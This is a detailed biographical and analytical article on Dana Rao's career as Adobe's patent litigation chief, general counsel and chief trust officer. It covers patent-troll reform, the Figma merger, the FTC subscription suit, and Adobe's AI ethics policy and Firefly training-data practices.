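# Dana Rao: from patent lawyer to general counsel and chief trust officer of Adobe

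## From electrical engineering to patent litigation, up to 2018

Dana Rao is a lawyer and former engineer who was general counsel of Adobe, the company that makes Photoshop and Acrobat, from 2018 to 2024. A general counsel is a company's chief lawyer, who runs its legal department and advises its chief executive and board. For the six years before that Rao ran Adobe's intellectual property and litigation work, at a time when patent suits took a bigger share of its legal budget than anything else. His career in outline:

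- Electrical engineering at Villanova University, a job as an engineer at the satellite maker GE Astro Space, then law school at George Washington University.
- Until about 2001: patent attorney at the law firm Fenwick & West.
- About 2001 to 2012: patent counsel at Microsoft.
- April 2012: vice president of intellectual property and litigation at Adobe.
- June 2018: general counsel, and in later years also chief trust officer, a title that added security to his duties.
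- September 2024: left Adobe.

Lawyers who want to represent inventors before the US Patent and Trademark Office must show scientific or technical training, which makes an engineering degree close to compulsory for this work. In Legal Business' *Dana Rao, vice president of intellectual property and litigation, Adobe*, Rao said that this leaves patent law with even fewer diverse candidates than engineering, which already has too few.

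A patent attorney writes the application for an inventor and argues with the government examiner who reviews it. Most of the skill is in writing the claims, the numbered sentences that define what nobody else may make, use or sell without permission. Other patent lawyers argue in court over what the claims mean. Rao did both kinds of work at Fenwick & West, along with licensing, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association that has hosted him as a speaker. In-house patent counsel works for one client and makes more of the decisions, such as which inventions to file applications for, whose patents to license, and whether to pay when somebody sues. Rao had that job at Microsoft for 11 years. According to his official Adobe biography, *Dana Rao* (2024), he was in charge of all patent matters for the entertainment and devices division, which made the Xbox.

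At Adobe he took charge of more than 3,000 patents and applications and all of the company's lawsuits. In 2013 he testified on Adobe's behalf before a House subcommittee in March and the Senate Judiciary Committee in December. His testimony gives a defendant's view, and the figures on Adobe's cases come from the company itself.

### How a patent troll makes money

Critics use the term "patent troll" for a firm that makes no product and earns money by asserting patents, usually ones it has bought. The neutral term is "patent assertion entity". The broader term "non-practising entity" also covers universities and research companies that license their inventions. Much of the argument in 2013 was about how to target patent assertion entities without also harming those universities and research companies.

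Patent claims against Adobe were rare before 2009 and then rose sharply. In his Senate statement, *Protecting Small Businesses and Promoting Innovation by Limiting Patent Troll Abuse* (2013), Rao counted 19 lawsuits in Adobe's history before 2009, compared with more than 20 patent cases in 2013 alone. Letters demanding payment rose from eight in all the years before 2009 to 33 in 2012. He told the House subcommittee that assertion entities brought about 85% of Adobe's patent litigation (House Judiciary Committee, *Abusive Patent Litigation*, 2013).

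The troll first buys a patent, which is often old and need not be particularly good. Janet Dhillon, general counsel of the department store JCPenney, told the House that her company faced patents 15 to 25 years old, and that most of the evidence that might invalidate them had vanished by then. The troll then files a complaint. A court template called Form 18 allowed the complaint to name the defendant and the patent and assert that some product infringed, without identifying the product or the patent claim. Within days, Adobe typically got a call offering a settlement.

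If the defendant refuses, discovery begins, in which each side demands the other's documents and questions its staff. A firm with no products and hardly any employees has almost nothing to hand over, while the defendant may have millions of pages. John Boswell, general counsel of the software company SAS, said the company collected more than 10 million documents in a case that it won before trial, at a cost of over $8 million. Unlike an ordinary competitor, a troll also has no products that the defendant could countersue over, so it can offer to settle for far less than a defence would cost. Rao said Adobe spent $3 million to $8 million to defend a patent case through trial. The company received offers of $50,000, $30,000 and even $11,000.

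Trolls also targeted Adobe's customers, since patent law allows suits against anyone who uses an invention. A grocery chain, for example, knows little about the software it runs and will often pay to settle. Many customers asked Adobe to indemnify them, meaning to cover their legal costs and damages if they were sued for using its products. Adobe had received more than 130 such requests since 2009, and Rao named Safeway, REI and L.L. Bean among the companies that made them. One troll filed 12 actions over a single Adobe product, against more than 200 defendants in 11 court districts, and Adobe had to defend ten customers in six of those districts.

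Suppose a patent troll demands $50,000 from a retailer. A defence through trial would cost $3 million, the bottom of Adobe's range, and the retailer would have a 90% chance of winning, close to the rate at which Rao said trolls lose. If it lost, it would owe $2 million in damages, a figure invented for the example. Fee shifting makes the losing side in a lawsuit pay the winner's legal fees, but the example assumes that if the retailer lost, a court would excuse it from paying the troll's fees because its defence was reasonable.

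| Retailer's choice | Cost without fee shifting | Cost with fee shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Fight and win (90%) | $3 million | $0 |
| Fight and lose (10%) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Average cost of fighting | $3.2 million | $500,000 |

Without fee shifting, a retailer certain to win would still spend sixty times as much on fighting as on settling. Fee shifting lowers the average cost of a fight to $500,000, which is still ten times the settlement, so a retailer considering only its own costs might settle anyway.

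Fee shifting changes the troll's position more. Without it, a trial is worth an average of $200,000 to the troll (10% of $2 million) before its own costs, and the troll can drop the case for free. With fee shifting, the troll also faces an average bill of $2.7 million (90% of $3 million), so the trial is worth minus $2.5 million. A defendant who knows this can refuse to pay and expect the troll to back down.

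Trolls' loss rate is less settled than Rao suggested. His figure of more than 90% came from a study of repeat patent litigants. At the House hearing, Philip Johnson, the chief patent lawyer at Johnson & Johnson, cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers study in which non-practising entities won about 24% of decided cases, against 31% to 33% for the comparison group. If the troll in the example has a 24% chance of winning, the trial is still worth minus $1.8 million to it, so the case for fee shifting largely holds, but a win rate that high contradicts the suggestion that nearly all these suits are worthless.

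### Adobe stops settling

By December 2013 Adobe had stopped settling claims it considered meritless. One entity had sued it three times in two years through three different shell companies, and Rao concluded that "Appeasement is not a strategy that works." In *Questions Of Senator Patrick Leahy*, his written answers after the hearing, Rao called the policy a strategic decision and compared paying patent trolls to paying an extortionist, who comes back for more.

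The policy was expensive even when it worked. Rao told the House that Adobe had spent $4 million on a trial it won, with no infringement and no damages. In 2014 Adobe beat Digital Reg, a Texas firm that had first sought $65 million and later $15 million. Shulman Bastian's *Adobe Prevails in Patent Dispute with Non-Practicing Entity* (2014) put Adobe's legal fees in that case at a reported $3 million.

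Four million dollars would pay for eighty settlements at $50,000 each, so fighting makes financial sense mainly for a company that expects many more suits and hopes to deter some of them. Rao's 2013 figures are too early to show whether Adobe deterred any. He conceded that most small businesses could not copy the policy.

Adobe usually couldn't recover its legal fees either. In one case, a patent troll sued an Adobe customer, and Adobe took up the customer's defense. The troll kept lowering its settlement offer, then gave up and promised never to sue over the patent, without receiving any payment. Adobe asked for its fees under Section 285 of the Patent Act, which lets a judge award them in "exceptional" cases. The judge refused, mainly because the case had never reached the merits, so the court couldn't tell whether the troll's position had been unreasonable. A troll could therefore collect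 settlements from defendants willing to pay and drop its suits against the rest, usually without owing their legal fees.

### The six reforms

Rao first asked for a stronger fee-shifting rule. At the time, courts awarded fees only if the loser's case was objectively unreasonable and the loser had acted in bad faith. Randall Rader, chief judge of the appeals court that hears patent cases, had counted fee awards in just 20 of 3,000 cases in 2011.

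In November 2013, Rao endorsed the Innovation Act, a House bill, on Adobe's behalf in *Bipartisan Agreement Exists! And It's in Patent Reform* (Rao, 2013). The bill would have reversed the presumption by making the loser pay the winner's legal fees unless the loser's position had a reasonable basis in law or fact, or special circumstances such as severe economic hardship applied. Rao argued that a troll that dropped its case early would have to pay under the bill.

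A fee award is worth little against a shell company with no assets, so his second reform would let a judge order a doubtful plaintiff to post a bond for the other side's fees. The third would pause suits against customers while the manufacturer fought the same patent in one court. The fourth would abolish Form 18 and require plaintiffs to say which product infringed which claim, and how.

Under the fifth, a party that wanted discovery beyond the core documents would pay for it, and most discovery would wait until the judge had decided what the patent's claims meant. Rao's reason for waiting was that many cases settle once both sides know how far the claims reach. In one recent case, the plaintiff had conceded non-infringement at that point and gone straight to appeal.

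The last reform would require demand letters to be honest. One patent holder was writing to Adobe's customers to ask for money without mentioning that Adobe had already bought a licence that covered them.

### The objections

People at the hearings disagreed about who else the remedies would hurt, though few denied that abuse existed. Graham Gerst, a lawyer whose firm represented both large technology companies and non-practising entities, told the House that many small and midsize companies already could not afford to enforce their patents, and that a loser-pays rule would make this worse. He said bonds might even help the largest trolls, because they could post the money and their smaller rivals could not. He also defended the trade in patents. His firm had sold a communication technology developer's patents to a non-practising buyer, the only kind willing to pay close to fair value, and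 investors had put some of the proceeds into new companies.

Representative John Conyers objected that the SHIELD Act was one-sided. This earlier House bill targeted plaintiffs who had neither invented nor used the technology they sued over. As he read it, the plaintiff could end up paying while a defendant who might have infringed paid nothing. Representative Hank Johnson worried that fees and bonds would make it too expensive for anyone without a product to enforce a valid patent.

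Senators raised similar doubts in December. Richard Durbin said a litigant would need "pretty deep pockets" under the House bill's rule, according to *From the Alliance*, a digest from the Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group. Tummarello (2013) reported in *Senate Dems criticize patent proposals* that Richard Blumenthal was "wary of overkill". Bossone (2013), of the biotechnology company Alnylam, warned in *Testimony of Steve Bossone, Ph.D* against creating uncertainty about the strength of patents in an industry that depends on long and risky research. He expected the discovery rule to add nine to twelve months to ordinary cases.

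Todd Dickinson, speaking for an association of intellectual property lawyers, argued that Congress should wait until the America Invents Act, the 2011 patent reform, had had a chance to work, according to Legal Newsline's *Innovation Act most likely to face additional hearings before Senate takes action*. He also thought many abusive demand letters were consumer fraud, which law enforcement already knew how to handle.

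Rao had answers to most of this. Under the bond provision he favoured, judges would have to consider whether a bond would burden the plaintiff's other business, which would protect a start-up, and the provision could exempt universities and named inventors. An inventor with a reasonable case would owe no fees even after losing. Fee awards against defendants who behaved badly would help inventors find lawyers, and cheaper discovery would help whichever side had less money. Rao accepted that judges should be free to depart from the discovery timetable. On demand letters, he replied that every letter carried the threat of a lawsuit, which better letters would not remove.

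The weak point is the word "reasonable". Rao himself reported that judges hesitated to award fees because patent cases are complex and they found it hard to tell whether a plaintiff's position had been unreasonable. That doubt protected the loser under the old rule, but it would count against the loser if the presumption were reversed, even when the loser is an honest inventor. The inventor might well avoid paying in the end, but would have to decide whether to sue without knowing that, with perhaps $3 million at stake. The exemptions Rao pointed to reduce this risk but don't remove it.

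### What Congress and the Supreme Court did

The House passed the Innovation Act in December 2013, but the Senate never voted on a counterpart. City Journal's *Smotherers of Invention* relays a report that the majority leader, Harry Reid, rejected the Senate bill because trial lawyers opposed it, and adds that there was more to the opposition than that. A second House attempt in 2015 also stalled. But the federal courts abolished Form 18 that December, giving Rao part of what he wanted on complaints.

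The Supreme Court acted first on fee shifting. In *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness*, decided in April 2014, it removed the requirement to prove both an unreasonable case and bad faith. The Court held that an exceptional case is one that stands out from others, either for the weakness of a party's position or for the unreasonable way the party litigated, and that trial judges decide this case by case. Rao had told the senators in writing that the Court might lower the standard but could not delete the word "exceptional" or reverse the presumption, and he was right. A defendant in Adobe's position no longer has to prove bad faith, but it still has to persuade the judge that its case stands out.

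### Software patents

At both hearings, Rao disagreed with critics who blamed the whole problem on software patents and wanted to abolish them. He supported the traditional rule against patents on abstract ideas, but warned against confusing "abstract" with "intangible". A program that removes blur from a photograph is intangible, but he considered it as much an invention as a machine. The Patent Office had a special procedure for challenging financial business-method patents, and Rao also opposed a plan to extend it to nearly all software patents.

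Adobe had once opposed all software patents. Brotz (1994), in *Adobe*, speaking for the company as its principal scientist, told a Patent Office hearing that copyright protected software well enough and that Adobe had built its original business without patents. Adobe had since won an infringement suit, but the case had cost it over $4.5 million and taken 3,500 hours of his own time. Brotz too wanted successful defendants to recover their costs. By Rao's day Adobe had come to support software patents, but it was still asking for that remedy.

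The Supreme Court ruled on the question in June 2014 in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a case about patents on a computerised way of managing financial transactions. It applied a two-step test in which a court asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether the rest of the claim adds an inventive concept. The Court held the patents invalid because carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not add an inventive concept.

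Rao came to like the result. In a 2017 article, which Techrights' *Adobe Speaks Out Against Patent Maximalism* (2017) quotes at length, he complained of a "patent gold rush". Annual US grants had risen from 123,147 to 333,583 in twenty years, and he did not believe that true inventions had kept pace. He gave his fullest account in a February 2018 debate, the Federalist Society's *Should Congress Amend Section 101 of the Patent Act?*. He said that software makes it easy to turn an idea into a product by routine means, so an applicant can be tempted to claim the idea itself and then demand money from hundreds of companies. In his view, a proper claim includes the "how", meaning the technical solution to a technical problem. Adobe wrote its claims that way, and in three years it had needed to appeal only 11 rejections on eligibility grounds and had won eight.

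This differed from the diagnosis he gave in 2013, when he told senators that for a troll "any patent will do" and blamed the cost of litigation. The two explanations are more or less compatible, since high costs make even a narrow patent worth asserting, and a vague one can be asserted against far more targets.

Robert Sachs, a patent lawyer and former Fenwick & West partner, answered that other sections of the Patent Act already dealt with vague and obvious claims, and that using eligibility to reject them was blocking good applications along with bad ones. He cited estimates that more than 60,000 applications had been abandoned after such rejections. The estimates don't show how many of those applications deserved a patent, and Adobe's eight wins are weak evidence of how applicants with smaller legal departments fared. Philip Johnson, also on the panel, said the rulings had set back medical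 diagnostics. Rao largely agreed with Johnson on that point, and saw more need for legislation in biotechnology than in software.

In 2024 Andrei Iancu, a former director of the Patent Office, was still asking Congress to settle the matter. Iancu (2024) said that the Office's 2019 guidance had made examiners' decisions more predictable but did not bind the courts. Courts still shift attorney fees only in cases that are exceptional under *Octane Fitness*, and *Alice* still governs whether software can be patented. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which is still a bill, would restore protection to inventions that recent rulings have excluded, according to the Federalist Society's *The Patent Eligibility Reform Act*.

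## General counsel and chief trust officer, 2018 to 2024

Adobe made Rao its general counsel in June 2018. He succeeded Mike Dillon, who was retiring, and reported to the chief executive, Shantanu Narayen. He was responsible for all of Adobe's legal and government relations matters, according to SalesTechStar's *Adobe Appoints Dana Rao as General Counsel*, a copy of the company's press release.

Narayen had wanted to promote somebody from inside. In SpotDraft's *From Engineer to Top Lawyer at Adobe and Microsoft with Dana Rao*, an interview recorded after Rao retired, Rao said four people were interested and Narayen asked each to email him a vision for Adobe and its legal department. Rao wrote about the business, how to run the legal department better, and AI, including who would own an AI system's output. He had published a law journal article on that question as a student in the 1990s.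 Narayen already knew him from a patent trial in which Rao had turned down a last-minute offer to drop the case because he wanted a verdict that would deter other plaintiffs. Narayen had asked Rao whether he believed in his own analysis, then let him go ahead, and Adobe won.

### Law and security under one executive

Rao's title in 2018 was general counsel and corporate secretary. Adobe added "chief trust officer" when it also put him in charge of its cybersecurity engineers. In December 2023 he said this had happened "a couple of years ago", which suggests 2021 or 2022. The title was in use by September 2022, when Kovacs, in *Adobe Creates Role of Chief Cybersecurity Legal Officer*, reported two senior appointments to what Adobe now called its Legal, Security and Policy organisation. Maarten Van Horenbeeck became chief security officer. Nubiaa Shabaka became chief privacy officer and took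 a new post overseeing the legal side of cybersecurity.

Rao described his organisation in a January 2024 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. AIPressRoom's *Adobe general counsel Dana Rao on AI, copyright* reprints the transcript. He oversaw about 700 people, roughly half in security and half in law and public policy. The legal side had separate teams for employment, privacy, corporate deals, sales contracts, international work, and intellectual property and litigation, and he preferred to have most of their heads report directly to him. He also managed the engineers who dealt with piracy and fraud. For a time, the head of investor relations reported jointly to him and the finance chief, as Adobe announced when it filled that post.

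The case for combining these functions rests mostly on Adobe's move to the cloud. When Adobe sold programs that ran on a customer's own computer, a security flaw mainly exposed that computer. Rao gave the example of Acrobat, which Adobe's engineers had enclosed in a "sandbox" so that an attacker who found a flaw could do little with it. By 2023 Adobe stored customers' data itself and ran many of its services on Amazon's and Microsoft's computers. Its lawyers signed contracts about how it would handle the data, and its security engineers had to keep those promises. If a salesperson wanted to promise more than the engineers could deliver, Rao could settle the argument, and he had the training to understand both sides.

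A general counsel is paid to defend the company, which makes him an awkward judge of whether it deserves trust. If hackers copy customers' files, the security chief may want to tell customers quickly and in detail so that they can protect themselves, while a lawyer who expects lawsuits has reason to disclose only what the law requires. If the two report separately to the chief executive, the chief executive is likely to hear about the disagreement, but if both report to the general counsel, he can settle it first. Legal advice is also usually confidential, so customers can seldom find out what a trust officer who is also the company's lawyer recommended.

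Rao answered that tension between the two groups remained but very rarely reached him. He could always go to Narayen, he said, and few people bothered to escalate a dispute that far because they knew Narayen would want to do the right thing. That may well be true, but Rao was the executive in charge, and staff may also stop escalating disputes because they expect to lose them.

### How he ran it

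Rao did not want colleagues to see his lawyers as the "Department of No". He gave the team a slogan, "Yes starts here", with an asterisk for the times when the answer was a definite no. If a plan was unlawful, the lawyers were supposed to find another way to reach the same goal. In one case, Adobe's business staff wanted to contact people using pirated copies of Photoshop, warn them that old copies could carry viruses and offer them a cheap subscription. Some countries restrict a company from contacting people with whom it has no contract, so Rao ruled out some of the proposed methods.

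Rao made big decisions in three stages. In "pre-commit", he listened to everyone with a stake. In "commit", he chose, and refused to reopen the question a month or two later. In "revisit", a year or two later, he asked whether the choice had worked and dropped it if it hadn't. He thought almost any decision was better than none, because people learn something even from a wrong one.

He traced his idea of the right thing to a job he had before law school, at the Justice Department under Attorney General Janet Reno. When she asked him what to do about a dispute between a state and a Native American tribe, he answered with President Clinton's electoral prospects in mind. Reno then asked what the right thing to do was, and he said the tribe was right. He told SpotDraft that as general counsel he tried to ask what was right for the world as well as for Adobe, and to look for an answer that suited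 both.

In the same interview, however, Rao said that companies are all "just trying to make a dollar" and that economic pressure shows what they are really like. This view is a little at odds with the title of chief trust officer, and it is a decent argument for outside checks on the company.

Rao's policy work extended beyond technology. In 2021 he wrote two posts on Adobe's blog setting out the company's support for the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill, and for the "Dreamers", immigrants who came to the United States as children without legal status.

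### The Figma deal

In September 2022 Adobe agreed to buy Figma for about $20 billion. Figma makes software for designing the screens of apps and websites, and it led that market. Adobe had a competing product, XD, but by Rao's account it had failed. XD brought in only $15 million a year in standalone sales, and by late 2023 fewer than five people worked on it, mostly fixing bugs. Rao said that when Adobe was considering the purchase, he had not known XD still existed.

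He therefore expected the deal to pass the usual antitrust test of whether the two companies compete for the same customers. He said Adobe's economic data showed no overlap in customers and that essentially no customers or competitors had complained. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority were more interested in future competition. Without the deal, Adobe might try again in product design, and Figma might expand into the kinds of tools Adobe sold.

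Rao replied that a company can do only a few things well. Figma had about 800 people and a clear plan, and he thought it fanciful that it would also build a product like Photoshop. He said regulators had assumed that the two companies would do everything they were able to do.

What he said about XD was good evidence that the companies barely competed in 2022, but weaker evidence of what Adobe would do next. A company willing to spend $20 billion to enter a market wants to be in it, and Adobe would still have most of that money if the purchase fell through. But Adobe had already spent years trying to build such a product and had failed, so it might not be able to compete even if it wanted to. Neither side could prove a forecast of this kind, and the dispute depended largely on which side had the burden of proof.

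It also ruled out a compromise. Regulators sometimes approve a merger if the buyer sells a product line or promises to keep a service open to rivals. Rao said that no such remedy could deal with products that neither company had built yet, so only abandoning the deal would resolve the regulators' concern. Nilay Patel, who hosts Decoder, asked why Adobe had not fought on, as Microsoft had for the games company Activision Blizzard. Rao replied that the European authorities had already published their objections, and Adobe had seen which of its arguments failed to persuade them. Their decision was due on 25 February 2024, and another two months of argument seemed unlikely to change it.

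Adobe and Figma called off the deal on 18 December 2023. Adobe (2023) said there was "no clear path" to approval in Europe and the UK, and that it strongly disagreed with the regulators' findings. It owed Figma a termination fee of $1 billion, or 5% of the price. Rao spoke to Decoder the next day and called the episode a perfect example of his decision routine. He said companies would have to take the future-competition argument seriously in later deals, because regulators were so interested in technology that "they don't mind bringing a case and losing it".

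In a class action filed in October 2023, some shareholders alleged that Adobe had misled investors in 2021 and 2022 about how serious a competitor Figma was and how well Adobe's own products could compete with it. At the time, Adobe was telling regulators that the two companies hardly competed. The two positions can be reconciled, since a rival can threaten a company's future business without taking its present customers, but the regulators had been making a similar argument.

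A federal judge dismissed the class action in March 2025 and in November refused to let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. They have appealed, according to Adobe's quarterly report for the period to 29 May (Adobe, 2026). Shareholders have also brought related suits against Adobe's officers and directors on the company's behalf, but these are on hold. Adobe denies wrongdoing in all the cases.

### The subscription lawsuit

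The US government's case concerned the way Adobe sold subscriptions. Some customers signed up for a year and owed an early termination fee if they cancelled sooner. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the important terms clearly and give subscribers a simple way to cancel.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began investigating in June 2022. It voted in March 2024 to authorise a lawsuit, and the Justice Department sued Adobe on 17 June. The government alleged that Adobe had hidden the fee in fine print and behind inconspicuous links, then used it to frighten customers out of leaving. Customers who still tried to leave faced unnecessary steps, delays, warnings and unsolicited offers, according to the department's *United States Files Complaint Against Adobe and Two Adobe Executives*. The two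 executives were David Wadhwani, who ran the digital media business, and Maninder Sawhney, a vice president for online sales.

The government did not sue Rao, but he was Adobe's chief lawyer throughout the investigation, and legal departments ordinarily check that sign-up pages disclose what the law requires. His lawyers may have warned against these practices and been overruled, or they may have approved them. Because legal advice is confidential, it is hard for anyone outside Adobe to tell which happened, and the same confidentiality makes it a problem to ask a company's lawyer to vouch for the company.

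Stratechery's *FTC Sues Adobe, The Legal Question, The Value of Doing Right* called Adobe's sales tactics "not that dark" in substance, but found the company's choices hard to justify and argued that treating customers properly would have been better business in the long run. Rao's own test, what is right for Adobe and for the world, seems to support that conclusion.

Adobe asked the court to dismiss the case in October 2024, shortly after Rao left. The judge refused in May 2025, and the two sides then began exchanging evidence. They reached a settlement on 12 March 2026 and filed their *Stipulation for Entry of Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2026) the next day. Adobe agreed to pay the government $75 million and to give affected customers $75 million worth of free services. Adobe (2026) disagreed with the claims and denied any wrongdoing.

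The cash payment is about one day of Adobe's revenue in the spring of 2026, so the new rules on its conduct may matter more. Adobe must disclose any early termination fee, and how it calculates the fee, before a customer signs up. It must also make cancelling easy and remind customers before a free trial of more than seven days turns into a paid subscription with such a fee. The settlement was to take effect once the court entered the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations*. The March filing is the latest step listed in Adobe's quarterly report.

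A Canadian law firm later filed a class action over similar allegations, on 7 May 2026, according to *Canadians could be part of a class-action lawsuit against Adobe* (Silvestre, 2026).

### The terms-of-use dispute

Earlier in June 2024, Adobe had asked users to accept updated terms of use under which it could access their content by automated and manual methods. Many photographers and designers took this to mean that Adobe could look through confidential work for their clients, or use it to train Firefly, the family of generative AI models it had launched the year before. Some said they would cancel their subscriptions.

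Adobe replied that it had never trained Firefly on customers' files and did not claim to own their work. It promised to rewrite the terms and published the new version on 18 June, the day after the government sued it over subscriptions. The new terms committed Adobe not to train generative AI on customers' content, except work they submitted to its stock-image marketplace.

The dispute was mostly about wording. Lawyers tend to draft terms broadly so that the company does not breach them by accident, but a customer who reads a broad permission may reasonably assume that the company plans to use it. Rao's office was responsible for both legal drafting and trust, so it should have been unusually good at foreseeing this misunderstanding. It did produce a clearer promise that customers could hold Adobe to within a couple of weeks.

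### Departure and succession

Rao left Adobe in September 2024. He wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted a break and more time with his family, and would look for his next challenge once he was "rested and recharged", according to Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief*. He told SpotDraft that he had spent the first two months mostly sleeping, after a 30-year career at a breakneck pace. At the time of that interview, he was writing a science fiction novel that drew on his work in law, technology and policy, and wanted to finish it before deciding whether to take another job.

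Gloria Chen, Adobe's chief people officer, ran the legal department in the interim. In May 2025 Adobe hired Louise Pentland as chief legal officer. She came from the streaming company Roku and had earlier been the top lawyer at Nokia and PayPal. She leads the legal and government relations teams and reported to Narayen when she joined, according to Governance Intelligence's *Adobe appoints former Disney and Roku lawyer Pentland as CLO* (2025).

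That is the job Rao started with in 2018, without the security engineers. A later Adobe profile lists security among the finance chief's duties, along with technology and operations. The profile doesn't date the change, but judging by Pentland's responsibilities, Adobe had probably separated law from security by the time she arrived. CFO Dive reported that the finance chief, Daniel Durn, resigned effective 15 June 2026 to join the chipmaker Marvell. Steven Day replaced him as interim finance chief.

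## AI ethics, training data and content labels at Adobe

Rao included AI in the vision he sent Narayen when he applied to be general counsel, and much of his public work in his last years at Adobe was about AI. He has said that the company set up an AI ethics team in about 2019. In February 2021, Adobe published three principles for its use of AI: accountability, responsibility and transparency.

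### Reviewing a new feature

Adobe's *Our Commitment to AI Ethics*, updated in October 2024, defines accountability as answering for what the company's AI tools do and correcting any harm. Responsibility means looking for bias and other harm before release, with special care over products that affect someone's job, housing, credit or health. Transparency means telling customers how Adobe uses AI. The review procedure matters more than these principles, because a company could agree to them all without changing any product.

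The team building an AI feature at Adobe first fills in an impact assessment, which covers the business problem the feature addresses and whether it could produce unintended results or reinforce stereotypes. Grace Yee, whose team did this work for Firefly, told Tech Brew (2024) that every AI feature goes through this step and that high-risk ones go on to an AI Ethics Committee and a Review Board. A tool that suggests fonts would presumably need only the assessment, while one that draws people from a written description needs closer review.

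Bias was the danger Rao talked about most. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, he said that the first time Adobe typed "lawyer" into Firefly, its image generator, every result was a white man (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2024). Rao, as general counsel, thought some of them should look like him. Adobe tested the model with hundreds of prompts, and he described two ways to fix the bias it found. Adobe could add more varied images to the training data, or it could put a filter on top of the model, which forces a more even mix of results but leaves the model itself as biased as before.

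It is less clear who can stop a feature. The principles include asking whether the benefits of using AI outweigh the harm of using it at all, which implies that the answer is sometimes no. But they describe the board as an overseer and a "sounding board", and they hold business leaders accountable without giving the board an explicit veto. Adobe's *Building responsible generative AI solutions for the new creative era* says the board "may" conduct a final review, while Jennifer Mulveny, an Adobe government relations director, told Business Today (2026) that every new AI tool must go through the board. Customers largely have to rely on Adobe's own account of how often the board changes or blocks anything.

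### Firefly's training images

An image generator is trained on hundreds of millions of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model produces a satisfactory picture for a given description. Most of Adobe's rivals had collected their pictures from the web without asking permission. Adobe launched its generator, Firefly, in March 2023, and trained it instead on photographs and illustrations that contributors had licensed to Adobe Stock, the company's stock-image marketplace. Moderators first filtered the images to keep copyrighted characters and brands out of the results.

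In *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) said Adobe chose this approach because the law on training was unsettled and business customers wanted pictures they could use without fear of a lawsuit. Adobe called the result "commercially safe". The smaller collection meant Adobe had to do more engineering work to reach the same quality.

Rao described the collection inconsistently. His written testimony said the first model used only Adobe Stock, and that Adobe might later add openly licensed images and images whose copyright had expired. In his opening statement he said the model had used all three. Under questioning he again said it had used only Adobe Stock, and both versions appear in his later written answers, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*. The legal difference is small because Adobe could lawfully use any of these images, but the vagueness is odd for a company that lists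 transparency among its principles.

Several Adobe Stock contributors told VentureBeat in 2023 that Adobe had trained Firefly on their work without notice. Their contract let Adobe use the work for "developing new features and services". Dean Samed, who had supplied more than 2,000 images, accepted that the training might therefore be legal but thought it unfair because Firefly would compete with him. Eric Urquhart said that when he joined in 2012, "no one was thinking about AI". Nathaniel Bach, an entertainment lawyer, said courts have disagreed on whether an old contract covers a new technology.

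Senator Thom Tillis later asked Rao in writing why Adobe had adopted an "opt-in approach", and Rao answered without correcting him. The contributors had opted in to selling stock pictures, not specifically to AI training. Adobe has paid them a discretionary yearly bonus since September 2023. When it made the fourth payment in September 2026, it still offered no way to opt out.

### The indemnity

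Adobe also promised to indemnify business customers against lawsuits over Firefly pictures. Rao had spent years dealing with customers' indemnity requests in patent cases, but now Adobe was advertising indemnity. It could afford to do so if it had judged the training data correctly.

The indemnity is narrower than the advertising suggests. According to Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024), customers must buy a plan that includes it. It covers claims that the picture itself infringes a patent, copyright or trademark, or violates somebody's privacy or publicity rights, but not claims arising from the customer's edits, other material the customer adds, or the context in which the picture appears. The customer's existing contract caps the amount Adobe pays.

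If a retailer generates a picture of a running shoe, adds three stripes in Photoshop, and a shoe company sues over the stripes, Adobe's indemnity would not cover the claim. Rao told the Senate that most creators would treat AI output as a first step and then change it, so a good deal of ordinary work includes changes that the indemnity does not cover.

### "Transformative" use

Rao never argued that other companies had to do what Adobe did. Fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission, depends on four factors. The two that matter most here are the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Copying that serves a new purpose is called "transformative", and this favours a finding of fair use.

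In his written testimony, Rao said that training on an image would typically be transformative because it extracts facts from the picture, such as what a cat looks like, to produce a software program, which is very different from a picture. He also said that the program generates a new image rather than pasting together old ones. He allowed that fair use might not apply if the output were substantially similar to a picture in the training data. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, took much the same view at the hearing. He compared training to the copying done by search engines and plagiarism detectors, which courts have allowed.

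Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who helped design Marvel's *Doctor Strange*, disputed the facts behind this. In *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz (2023) cited researchers who found that about 1.88% of generated images closely reproduced training pictures. They searched less than 0.06% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher. Even so, most of the output would be new, and the dispute over that output is about competition with artists.

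Rao also wanted governments to support broad access to data, "whether it is through fair use or other means". He argued that a model trained on more images makes fewer mistakes and is less biased. But when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether a company could build a sophisticated model using copyrighted work only with consent, he said "Absolutely", and that Adobe had done it.

Adobe already owned a marketplace with hundreds of millions of images, while a start-up would have to buy or license a similar collection. A law requiring consent for AI training would probably have hurt Adobe's rivals more than Adobe, so Rao's opposition to one looks less self-serving. But Adobe might later want to train without consent itself. Rao told Tillis that access to training data mattered especially where no large licensed collection was available.

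### Consent or opting out

Rao proposed a "Do Not Train" tag for artists who objected to AI training on their work. Artists would attach the tag to their files, and companies collecting images would respect it. He also proposed a federal right against AI impersonation.

Ortiz wanted companies to get permission before training on people's work. She had found nearly all her work in the collections used to train popular image generators, and was suing Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt. Opting out came too late for her, because developers had no practical way to remove a picture's influence from a trained model. It also unfairly put the work on artists, who would have to find out which companies had their pictures, follow every new model, and watch for copies that other people had posted. Many people would never know they had anything to opt out of. Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music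 Group similarly said that it is hard to opt out "if you don't know what has been opted in".

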